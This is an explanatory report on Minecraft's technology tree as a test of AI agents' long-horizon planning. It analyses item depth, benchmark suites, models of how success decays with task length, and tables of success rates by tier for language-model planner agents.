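# Minecraft's Technology Tree as a Test of Long-Horizon Planning, and Why Success Falls with Task Depth

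## How the technology tree works and how it is made into a test

Minecraft is a video game from Mojang Studios in which players dig up cubic blocks and turn them into tools, buildings and machines. Better tools are made from materials that players need simpler tools to dig. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond. Players call this order the technology tree, and since at least 2019 AI researchers have used it to test whether an agent, meaning a program that plays by itself, can complete a long task. They name an item, start the agent with nothing, and count how often it obtains the item before time runs out. Agents usually obtain wooden tools often and diamond tools seldom. Whether that drop reflects poor planning depends on details of the game and the test.

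### Mining, crafting and smelting

The game builds each world from a random number, the seed, so an agent cannot memorise where things are. One attempt may begin in a forest and the next in a desert with no tree in sight. *Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 79 kinds of terrain and 975 obtainable items in version 1.16.5, which many of the tests use. In survival mode, the usual setting for tests, the player starts with no items and can die. Dangers include lava underground and the monsters that come out at nightfall, about ten minutes after play begins at dawn.

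Players advance through the tree by mining, crafting and smelting. Mining means holding the attack button on a block until it breaks, then picking up what it drops. Crafting combines items by a fixed recipe. For example, one log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks. Players can craft simple recipes anywhere, but tools need a crafting table, which takes four planks to make. Smelting uses fuel to heat an item in a furnace, and turns iron ore into iron ingots. A furnace takes eight cobblestone to make.

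A player can collect wood with bare hands. Stone and ore can be broken with anything, but they drop nothing useful unless the player uses a good enough pickaxe. Stone, which drops as cobblestone, needs at least a wooden pickaxe, iron ore needs a stone one, and diamond needs an iron one. Every pickaxe is made from two sticks and three pieces of the material it is named after, so the player makes each later pickaxe from material mined with the previous one.

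The tree branches after iron. An iron pickaxe can mine gold, diamond and redstone (a mineral that players use like electrical wiring), and none of the three requires the others. Published descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. The supplement to *Optimus-2*, a 2025 successor to Optimus-1, places redstone a level above diamond, but its plans for making a compass use an iron pickaxe to mine redstone, as the game allows.

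### A diamond pickaxe, worked backwards

The recipes and tool rules together form a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first is needed to obtain the second. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, write each arrow as a triple (u, q, v), meaning that item v requires q units of item u. The graph has no cycles, so anyone can start at the goal and trace the arrows backwards until they reach items with no requirements. Every item on these paths, including the goal, is a sub-goal.

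A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which takes three iron ingots and two more sticks. Making the ingots requires iron ore and a furnace. Mining the ore requires a stone pickaxe, and both the stone pickaxe and the furnace require cobblestone. Mining cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe, whose materials all come from trees. The table lists these steps in an order that a player could follow.

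| Sub-goal | Quantity | Action | Materials used up | Tool or station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 3 | Mine | None | None |
| Planks | 11 | Craft | 3 logs | None |
| Stick | 8 | Craft | 4 planks | None |
| Crafting table | 1 | Craft | 4 planks | None |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | Craft | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Cobblestone | 11 | Mine | None | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | Craft | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
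| Furnace | 1 | Craft | 8 cobblestone | Crafting table |
| Iron ore | 3 | Mine | None | Stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | 3 | Smelt | 3 iron ore, fuel | Furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | Craft | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Diamond | 3 | Mine | None | Iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | 1 | Craft | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | Crafting table |

The quantity of each material is the sum of what the recipes need. The four pickaxes need two sticks each, and those eight sticks take two rounds of the stick recipe, which use four planks. The crafting table needs another four planks and the wooden pickaxe three, for a total of 11. A log gives four planks, so three logs are enough, with one plank left over. Using a tool or station does not consume it, so one crafting table serves for everything. Smelting also requires fuel, but a little extra wood or a lump of coal will do. *Video PreTraining (VPT)*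 (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI agent that learned to burn its old wooden pickaxes as fuel.

The player has little choice about the order. They can make the sticks before or after the crafting table, and can build the furnace at any point between getting the cobblestone and smelting the ore. If the player gets the full amount of each item at one time, there are six valid orders for the thirteen items.

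Quantities are easier to get wrong, and some published plans do get them wrong. The diamond pickaxe plans in *Optimus-2* match the table on sticks, cobblestone, iron and diamonds, but mostly specify nine logs and 35 planks, about three times what the recipes need. The surplus only wastes time, but a shortfall is worse. Lee and colleagues reprint a human-written plan for mining a diamond that correctly lists three iron ore as a requirement, but its numbered steps collect only two. An agent that followed those steps exactly would be one ingot short of an iron pickaxe.

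### Depth, quantity and horizon

The depth of an item is the number of sub-goals required to get it from an empty inventory, counting the item itself. A wooden pickaxe has depth 5, a stone pickaxe 7, an iron pickaxe 11, a diamond 12 and a diamond pickaxe 13. The furnace is eighth in the table but has depth 7, because it does not require a stone pickaxe.

Published sub-goal counts often follow other rules. Li and colleagues give 10 for a stone pickaxe, 13 for an iron one and 15 for a diamond one. They also give 15 for mining a diamond, although the diamond has to come before the diamond pickaxe. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, put the diamond at more than 20. The results table in the supplement to *Optimus-2* lists 23 sub-goals for a compass, but the plans printed a few pages earlier reach one in 13 steps. The counts differ partly because of what is counted as a step. For example,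 the same supplement's picture sequence for an iron sword includes digging deeper to look for ore as a separate step, which adds nothing to depth as defined here because it produces no item. Counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

A task's depth does not depend on how many of each item it requires. Gathering 60 logs takes far longer than gathering one, but both tasks have depth 1. Similarly, a diamond shovel and a diamond pickaxe both have depth 13, although the shovel needs one diamond and the pickaxe needs three.

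The horizon is the length of a task or an attempt, in time or in game steps, where a step is normally a twentieth of a second. It grows with depth, but very unevenly. Baker and colleagues timed experienced players whom they had hired:

| Item | Depth | Median time for a proficient player | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 3 | 50 seconds | About 970 |
| Wooden tools | 5 | 1.2 minutes | About 1,390 |
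| Stone tools | 7 | 2.3 minutes | About 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 13 | Over 20 minutes | Over 24,000 |

The last figure has no exact value because the players obtained the pickaxe in fewer than half of their 20-minute attempts. The first seven sub-goals took about 20 seconds each, but the remaining six must have averaged at least about three minutes.

Most of that time is spent looking for things. The agent that Li and colleagues built needed 6,157 steps on average to craft an iron pickaxe from nothing, and 20,782 to mine one diamond. The diamond is only one sub-goal beyond the iron pickaxe, yet it took some 14,600 more steps, over twice as many as the eleven sub-goals before it. This comparison is rough because attempts at the iron pickaxe had to finish within 12,000 steps and attempts at the diamond within 36,000, so the iron average leaves out the slowest runs, and the diamond figure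 rests on about six successes in 64 attempts. Still, there is little doubt that the diamond takes longer than the earlier sub-goals, since diamonds lie only near the bottom of the world, are very rare even there, and the dependency graph doesn't show where to dig for them.

### Planner and controller

An agent has to decide what to get next and then get it. Many recent agents split this work between a planner and a controller. The planner, usually a large language model (a program trained on text, such as GPT-4), chooses the sub-goals and their order. The controller takes one sub-goal at a time, such as "mine 11 cobblestone", and performs the walking, turning, digging and clicking needed to complete it.

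Agents differ widely in how much planning the language model does. In XENON, the agent of Lee and colleagues, an ordinary graph search works backwards from the goal and adds up the quantities. The language model then only chooses whether to mine, craft or smelt each item, and XENON skips this step when an earlier choice has already worked. In Li and colleagues' agent, the planner receives the relevant part of the graph, already sorted, and an image of the screen, then writes the whole plan at once. Another component compares images from time to time to judge whether the current sub-goal is finished, still going well or in need of a new plan. The planner described in *MineEvolve* (2026) keeps the completed steps after repeated failures and rewrites only the rest.

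All three of these agents use the same controller, STEVE-1, at least when they play from the screen. STEVE-1 is a neural network that carries out short written instructions. It was developed from the model of Baker and colleagues, which has no separate planner. That model is a single network that turns recent screen images into key presses and mouse movements. It learned any order of steps it follows in training, so nobody can read its plan and check it against the dependency graph.

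The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed at planning or at execution. An agent that never obtains an iron pickaxe may have left the furnace out of its plan, or it may have had a correct plan but fallen into a lake while carrying it out.

### Native control and code control

The difficulty of the controller's job depends on the controls. Under native control, the agent plays as people do, from screen images, with keyboard and mouse. Baker and colleagues' agent acts 20 times a second and needs 60 attack actions in a row to break one log, even when it already faces the tree. A beginner that chose at random, with even odds, whether to attack at each step would have a chance of one half to the 60th power, or about one in a billion billion, of getting the log on a given try. To craft, the agent must open a menu and drag items into the right slots with the cursor.

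Under code control, the agent acts through programs. It reads its position, surroundings and inventory as data and calls a ready-made function to find a block, walk to it and dig it out. A sub-goal that takes hundreds of key presses under native control becomes one line of code.

Some well-known tests combine mouse and keyboard control with higher-level commands. Li and colleagues describe their agent's controls in the main text as mouse and keyboard only, but their appendix adds two commands, craft and smelt, which work instantly if the agent has the right materials. Lee and colleagues use the same setup. The commands remove the fiddly menu work, which accounts for nine of the thirteen sub-goals of a diamond pickaxe (eight to craft and one to smelt), but the agent still has to dig and search. Success rates in this mixed setting are therefore not comparable with those under full native control,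 even for the same item.

### The test environments

*MineRL* (2019) introduced a large collection of recorded human play and a set of tasks named after the item to obtain, such as ObtainIronPickaxe and ObtainDiamond. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021), the player in ObtainDiamond starts with no items in a random world, and the attempt ends when the player obtains a diamond, dies or reaches 15 minutes. The agent earns a reward the first time it obtains each prerequisite, with exponentially larger rewards for later items, so researchers can see how far an attempt got even if it ended without a diamond. Researchers also used the human recordings to graph which item people obtained directly after which. These graphs show what players tended to do rather than what the game requires, but they support the observation in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on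 Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) that most of the hierarchy for a diamond is also the hierarchy for an iron pickaxe. By this report's count, the two share 11 of the diamond's 12 sub-goals. Later researchers continued to use MineRL to connect agents to the game through screen images and low-level actions.

MineDojo, from 2022, is a broader platform. Its tasks are described in ordinary language, and it provides videos, wiki pages and forum posts for agents to learn from. It also lets an agent craft with a single command. Zheng and colleagues found duplicates in its task list, such as two entries for building the same kind of portal, and projects that even people could not complete. These problems mostly affect its creative tasks. When the task is to obtain an item, the goal is clear and a program can check the inventory.

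Mineflayer is a JavaScript library that lets programs play Minecraft. Agents controlled through code usually use it, calling functions that craft, smelt or mine a named item.

MC-TextWorld has the game's recipes and tool rules but no landscape. The agent reads its inventory as text and types actions such as "mine diamond", which succeeds immediately if the agent has an iron pickaxe. The agent doesn't have to search for resources or avoid hazards such as drowning, so if it fails, it has the steps or the quantities wrong.

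### The usual protocol and the 67 goals

A typical test now runs as follows. The experimenters name a goal item, place the agent in a random world with an empty inventory, and let it play until it succeeds, dies or reaches a limit on steps. One such attempt is an episode. The success rate for an item is the share of its episodes in which the agent obtained it:

success rate (%) = 100 × successful episodes ÷ all episodes

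The success rate for a group of items is normally the average of their individual rates. Li and colleagues ran most of their items at least 30 times. With 30 episodes, a single lucky find raises an item's rate by more than three percentage points, which matters much more at 5% than at 95%.

Their suite of 67 goals is now commonly used to test agents with language-model planners. They sorted the goals into seven groups and took into account how long people need when setting the step limits. The full list below comes from Lee and colleagues, who use the same goals and limits.

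| Group | Goals | Items | Limit in steps | Limit in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | Stick, crafting table, bowl, chest, ladder; wooden axe, hoe, pickaxe, shovel, sword | 3,600 | 3 |
| Stone | 9 | Charcoal, furnace, smoker, torch; stone axe, hoe, pickaxe, shovel, sword | 7,200 | 6 |
| Iron | 16 | Iron nugget, iron bars, bucket, chain, hopper, rail, shears, tripwire hook, blast furnace, smithing table, stonecutter; iron axe, hoe, pickaxe, shovel, sword | 12,000 | 10 |
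| Gold | 6 | Gold ingot; golden axe, hoe, pickaxe, shovel, sword | 36,000 | 30 |
| Redstone | 6 | Activator rail, compass, dropper, note block, piston, redstone torch | 36,000 | 30 |
| Diamond | 7 | Diamond, jukebox; diamond axe, hoe, pickaxe, shovel, sword | 36,000 | 30 |
| Armor | 13 | Shield; boots, chestplate, helmet and leggings in iron, gold and diamond | 36,000 | 30 |

Most of these groups are tiers of items at about the same stage of the tree. Armor is an exception because it ranges from iron to diamond. Iron boots and an iron pickaxe both have depth 11, but the boots belong to the armor group and have a time limit three times as long. The rows also don't get steadily deeper after iron. A golden pickaxe has depth 14, one more than a diamond pickaxe, because gold ore, unlike diamonds, needs smelting.

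The worlds in this suite are also easier than the ordinary game. Li and colleagues put the normal chance of a diamond at 0.0846% in the layers where diamonds occur and raised it to 20%, for their human players as well, to reduce the effect of luck. They also brightened the agent's view at night. Lee and colleagues took the ore procedure from the published program and describe it in more detail. At each step there is a 10% chance that the program places ore near the agent, at most once per height level in an episode. The kind of ore depends on the agent's depth, so an agent that keeps digging down will meet coal, then iron, then gold and redstone, then diamond, in roughly that order. The stated aim is to keep the controller's weak searching from hiding differences in planning. Success rates from this suite therefore overstate how well the same agents would do in an unmodified world.

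Some studies use a different task list. Lee and colleagues extend it to 100 and then 120 goals for some experiments. *MineEvolve* draws 70 tasks in seven similar groups from the MCU benchmark, adds some trading and repairing, and puts gold among its easy groups even though gold ore needs an iron pickaxe. The overall figures also cover different tasks. Li and colleagues leave wood and stone out of theirs, while *MineEvolve* averages over all 70 tasks, 21 of them in the wood and stone groups, so the same agent would look considerably stronger by *MineEvolve*'s measure.

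## Why success should fall as the chain of steps grows

An agent that misses any one of the thirteen sub-goals for a diamond pickaxe doesn't get the pickaxe. Its chance of success is therefore the chance of completing the first sub-goal, times the chance of completing the second once it has the first, and so on to the end. If all of these chances equal p, the success rate for an item of depth n is

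success = p^n

| Chance per sub-goal | Wooden pickaxe (depth 5) | Stone pickaxe (7) | Iron pickaxe (11) | Diamond pickaxe (13) | Half-life in sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 88% | 69 |
| 95% | 77% | 70% | 57% | 51% | 13.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 48% | 31% | 25% | 6.6 |

The half-life is the number of sub-goals over which the success rate halves:

half-life = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

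Small differences in p have a large effect on the half-life. Cutting the failure rate per sub-goal from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the half-life, and cutting the rate from 10% to 1% makes the half-life about ten times as long.

So an agent's success can fall with depth even if the agent doesn't get worse at anything. But if p is constant, success should fall only slightly between iron and diamond, since a diamond pickaxe needs only two more sub-goals than an iron one. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe in half of its episodes should make a diamond one in 44%. A much bigger drop means that the sub-goals are not equally hard, that the agent is running out of time, or that it is losing progress it had made.

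### Changing one assumption at a time

The cases below use made-up numbers to show how each change bends the curve.

Agents can often retry a failed sub-goal. If one try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent whose tries work 60% of the time would make a diamond pickaxe in about one episode in 800 if it had a single try at each sub-goal. With three tries at each, it completes each sub-goal 93.6% of the time and makes the pickaxe in 42% of episodes. Success still decays smoothly as sub-goals are added, but the half-life rises from 1.4 sub-goals to 10.5. This assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which is often wrong. For example, an agent that leaves the furnace out of its plan will fail all three tries for the same reason.

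Retries also take time, and all the sub-goals share one time limit. If an agent never fails a sub-goal but takes an average of one minute on each, with a standard deviation of half a minute, its total time for n sub-goals averages n minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √n. With a ten-minute limit, it will almost always finish seven sub-goals and hardly ever thirteen. Success therefore drops sharply at a depth that depends on the time limit the experimenters set. With 20 minutes, the same agent would nearly always get the diamond pickaxe.

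If an agent takes m minutes on average to find a rare ore, and is equally likely to find it in any minute, its chance of finding the ore within T minutes is 1 − e^(−T/m). With an average search of 20 minutes and 30 minutes left, the agent has a 78% chance of finding one diamond. If it needs three and has to find each separately, its chance is 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x is T/m, or 19%. An agent could therefore make diamond shovels, which take one diamond, far more often than diamond pickaxes, which take three. The real gap is smaller because diamonds often lie in clusters.

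Some failures undo earlier work. A player who dies drops everything they were carrying, and one whose pickaxe wears out has to make another. Suppose an agent must complete thirteen sub-goals in a row, succeeds at each 90% of the time, and has 20 tries in all. It finishes 43% of the time if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but nearly always if it only has to retry the failed sub-goal. With restarts and no limit on tries, the average number of tries needed grows faster than the number of sub-goals, from seven for five sub-goals to 29 for thirteen.

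One sub-goal may be far harder than the rest. If an agent completes each sub-goal 99% of the time, except for obtaining a diamond, which it does 10% of the time, it makes an iron pickaxe in 90% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 9%. Someone who saw only the 9% figure and assumed all sub-goals were equally hard would estimate an 83% success rate for each, and would wrongly expect the agent to make an iron pickaxe in only 13% of episodes.

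Finally, some worlds are harder than others. Suppose half of the episodes start in a forest, where the agent completes each sub-goal 99% of the time, and half in a desert, where it completes each one 70% of the time. Overall, it completes the first sub-goal 84.5% of the time. But among the episodes that complete twelve sub-goals, 98.6% complete the thirteenth, because almost all of those episodes began in a forest. The agent seems to improve along the way, even though its success rate in each world stays the same. The same thing happens when a test pools strong agents with weak ones.

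| Case | Depth 5 | Depth 7 | Depth 11 | Depth 13 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tries at 60% each | 72% | 63% | 48% | 42% | Smooth decay |
| Ten-minute limit | 100% | 99% | 27% | 5% | Cliff |
| Rare ore, three separate finds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% | One sudden drop |
| Failure means starting again, 20 tries | 99% | 93% | 60% | 43% | Slow fall, then a steeper one |
| One very hard sub-goal | 95% | 93% | 90% | 9% | One sudden drop, then level |
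| Easy and hard worlds mixed | 56% | 51% | 46% | 44% | Early drop, then flattening |

Success can drop sharply at diamond for several reasons that don't involve the planner getting worse at deeper steps. Giving the agent more time helps to distinguish them. If the time limit causes the drop, the drop moves to deeper items. If success depends on a random search, it rises gradually towards 100%. If the agent can't do the hard sub-goal, extra time changes little.

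### Conditional success

Milestone data show where episodes end. If the later item requires the earlier one, the conditional success rate is

conditional success = episodes that reached the later milestone ÷ episodes that reached the earlier one

Here is an invented set of 1,000 episodes in which the agent always tries for a diamond:

| Milestone | Episodes that reached it | Share of all episodes | Share of episodes that reached the previous milestone | Average chance per sub-goal |
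|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 600 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Stone pickaxe | 450 | 45% | 75% | 87% |
| Iron pickaxe | 360 | 36% | 80% | 95% |
| Diamond | 306 | 31% | 85% | 85% |

The overall success rate falls at every milestone, while the conditional rate, measured only among episodes that reached the previous milestone, rises. An episode that never produced a stone pickaxe can't produce an iron one, so a falling overall rate isn't evidence that the later steps are harder.

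The last column shows the geometric mean success rate per sub-goal, which corrects for the uneven spacing of the milestones. A wooden pickaxe takes five sub-goals, so its figure is the fifth root of 60%. The next three milestones add two, four and one sub-goals. By this measure, the diamond is the hardest sub-goal in the table, even though it has the highest conditional rate.

Conditional rates for late milestones are also imprecise because few episodes get that far. If 20 episodes produce an iron pickaxe and two of those go on to a diamond, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Both counts should also come from the same episodes. In the 67-goal suite, the iron pickaxe and the diamond have different time limits, so the ratio of their success rates depends on the limits as well as the tasks, and could exceed 100%.

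Like the total, a conditional rate doesn't show whether the planner or the controller failed. If the planner chooses the right sub-goal 99% of the time and the controller completes it 96% of the time, the agent succeeds at about 95% of its sub-goals. Swapping the two figures gives the same result. To separate planning errors from control errors, researchers have to inspect the plans or replace one part with an oracle.

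### Half-lives in software tasks

The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its success rate, estimated from a fitted curve, is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent itself may take much less or more time.

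Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these results follow the simplest model, with human minutes in place of steps. The agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, provided it hasn't failed already. If h is the half-life, then

success on a task of t minutes = 2^(−t/h)

Under the exponential model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord drew exponential curves over the data for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, which need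 two parameters instead of one.

The expected drop in success depends on whether the constant risk is per minute or per sub-goal. Based on the times of Baker and colleagues' players, an agent whose chance of success halves with every ten minutes a human needs would make a wooden pickaxe 92% of the time and a diamond one at most 25% of the time. If the same 92% came from a constant risk per sub-goal, the agent would make the diamond pickaxe 81% of the time. The tiers are so unevenly spaced in time that a smooth decay per minute looks like a sudden drop when plotted by tier.

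METR's time horizon estimates have risen considerably since 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a systematic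 error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With a constant hazard and a half-life of 40 hours, an agent would complete 99% of the tasks that take a person 20 minutes. Its success rate at making a diamond pickaxe could differ, because an agent's half-life depends on the kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar trends in other fields but very different horizons.

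### Objections to a constant hazard

The model doesn't fit human results. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. From that, the model predicts 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would flatten the curve, and that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could do the same to the curves for AI agents.

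Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the hazard were the same for every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about one task in twenty. For this agent, a 50% success rate mostly means that it can do some of the tasks but not others.

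Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for the models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

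Later analysts fitted curves that let the hazard change with time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that one set of fits showed a declining hazard for both people and leading models, and that Ord changed his mind as a result. But Zhao also proves that such curves can't establish whether the hazard declines during a task, because when tasks differ in difficulty, the same falling curve can come from agents whose risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as they work.

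Repeated runs of the same tasks help show whether some are harder for an agent than others. If an agent succeeds half the time at some task length and all tasks of that length are equally hard for it, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no declining hazard in any main analysis, and several leading models seemed to have a rising one. This interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own.

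Zhao tested this requirement with chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48, even though those first 24 steps were identical. Three further experiments, one with a different model, gave the same result. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on the other model. These are arithmetic puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to games. It would be easy to run the same check in Minecraft by comparing how often an agent gets a wooden pickaxe when that is its goal and when it is on its way to a diamond.

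### Errors in carrying out a correct plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the named word specified the next step.

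All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above one half for 68 turns, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When they made all of these answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy to some extent. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Very large models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of past mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate when the history contained wrong answers.

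The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition carried the same risk of error, the success rates per addition would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would hardly show on a short test, but it let GPT-5 do about eighteen times as many additions.

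A model can therefore fail more often as tasks get longer, even when its plan is correct throughout. The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly success would fall in Minecraft, because Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after any mistake, even if the model later corrected it. A Minecraft agent that walks the wrong way can usually turn round. On the other hand, finding iron is far more complicated than adding two numbers and can go wrong in many more ways.

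### Lengthening tasks on purpose

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, lengthened more realistic tasks in two ways. For operating-system and database work, they added steps the agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions. For websites and a simulated robot, they joined several tasks into one. They then ran GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet at each length, as part of a collection of more than 3,100 recorded attempts.

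Success usually fell slowly at first and then abruptly. The abrupt drop came very early in website tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks, while success on the robot tasks fell steeply from the start. A constant chance p of success per step can't explain a slow fall followed by an abrupt one, because the chance of completing n steps, p^n, loses the most percentage points at the beginning. A time limit could explain it, as could a hard step that appears only once tasks reach a certain length, or mistakes that build on one another.

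Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. They put 72.5% of failures under risks that arise while the agent works and 27.5% under limits of its design, such as running out of memory or forgetting an instruction. They conclude that planning and memory errors dominate long tasks. But the 72.5% also includes misread instructions, changes in the environment and the build-up of earlier mistakes, so it doesn't measure planning errors alone. The labels were reasonably consistent in a small check of 40 failed attempts. Two human experts reached an agreement score of 0.61, and the language model and one expert reached 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

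Minecraft appears only among their illustrations. One describes an agent that can make wood and stone tools but fails at iron and beyond, and attributes the failure to forgetting what it had learned. A time limit or scarce ore would produce the same pattern of success. Even where planning errors cause most failures on long tasks, the planner may be no worse at each decision, because a longer task gives it more decisions to get wrong. A planner that makes one mistake in every hundred decisions will spoil about 5% of five-decision tasks and 39% of fifty-decision tasks. To show that planning itself gets worse with length, researchers would have to measure errors per decision rather than count failed tasks.

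## Benchmark tables: success by tier for language-model planners

Agents with language-model planners have high success rates through the stone tier, but the rates roughly halve at iron and fall by about another three quarters at diamond. If every sub-goal had the same chance of success, the rates would fall smoothly from wooden tools to diamond ones. Newer language models raise the iron and diamond rates by several percentage points, but the pattern stays the same.

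### The common design

Most of these agents run their planner and controller in the same loop. A program checks the inventory, and when the item for the current sub-goal appears, the agent moves on to the next one. If the item doesn't appear in time, or the agent stops making progress, the planner receives a description of the situation and can change the plan. In *MineEvolve*, for example, each sub-goal has a check, such as "at least one oak log in the inventory", and a time-out, such as 60 seconds.

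The controller is usually STEVE-1, which remembers only about the last six seconds of play, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *StructAgent* (2026). An agent that walks past iron ore while looking for wood will not remember where the ore was.

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEPS, one of the first agents of this kind. When a sub-goal fails, DEPS describes the game state in text, and the language model explains what went wrong (for example, that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe) and rewrites the plan. If several sub-goals could come next, a small network picks the one predicted to take the fewest steps.

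JARVIS-1, also from 2023, added a memory that stores plans that worked, along with what the agent saw at the time. The agent looks up similar cases before planning a new task.

Optimus-1, a 2024 agent by Li and colleagues, added a graph of recipes so the language model no longer had to recall them. Its memory also included failures. Its planner was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

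Optimus-2, from 2025, replaced the STEVE-1 controller with its own network, which chooses actions based on the goal, what the agent sees and what it has just done.

In 2026, MineEvolve returned to STEVE-1 and focused on learning from execution. It records skills from successful sub-goals and remedies from failed ones. For example, if an agent keeps moving near a tree without collecting wood, the remedy is for the planner to have it clear the blocks in its way first.

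### Rates by tier

*MineEvolve* reran the four older agents with five recent language models, using the same 70 tasks, worlds and time limits for all of them. These are the success rates with Qwen3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Gold | Redstone | Diamond | Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 without a planner | 26% | 19% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
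| DEPS | 83% | 68% | 16% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| JARVIS-1 | 92% | 88% | 35% | 11% | 23% | 8% | 15% |
| Optimus-1 | 98% | 93% | 45% | 8% | 28% | 8% | 15% |
| Optimus-2 | 99% | 92% | 51% | 9% | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| MineEvolve | 98% | 93% | 52% | 10% | 31% | 15% | 23% |

A planner clearly helps. STEVE-1 without one almost never makes anything from iron, while even DEPS does so in about one attempt in six. Since JARVIS-1, success on wood and stone tasks has had little room to improve, and most of the progress has been on iron tasks, where the rate rose from 35% to 52%. The best agent still fails at nearly half of the iron tasks and about six in seven diamond tasks.

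### How much a better language model helps

The same agent, MineEvolve, did somewhat better with stronger planner models:

| Planner model | Wood | Stone | Iron | Gold | Redstone | Diamond | Armor | All 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97% | 91% | 51% | 9% | 29% | 11% | 22% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 98% | 93% | 52% | 10% | 31% | 15% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99% | 93% | 55% | 14% | 34% | 13% | 27% | 52% |
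| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 93% | 56% | 14% | 31% | 17% | 28% | 53% |
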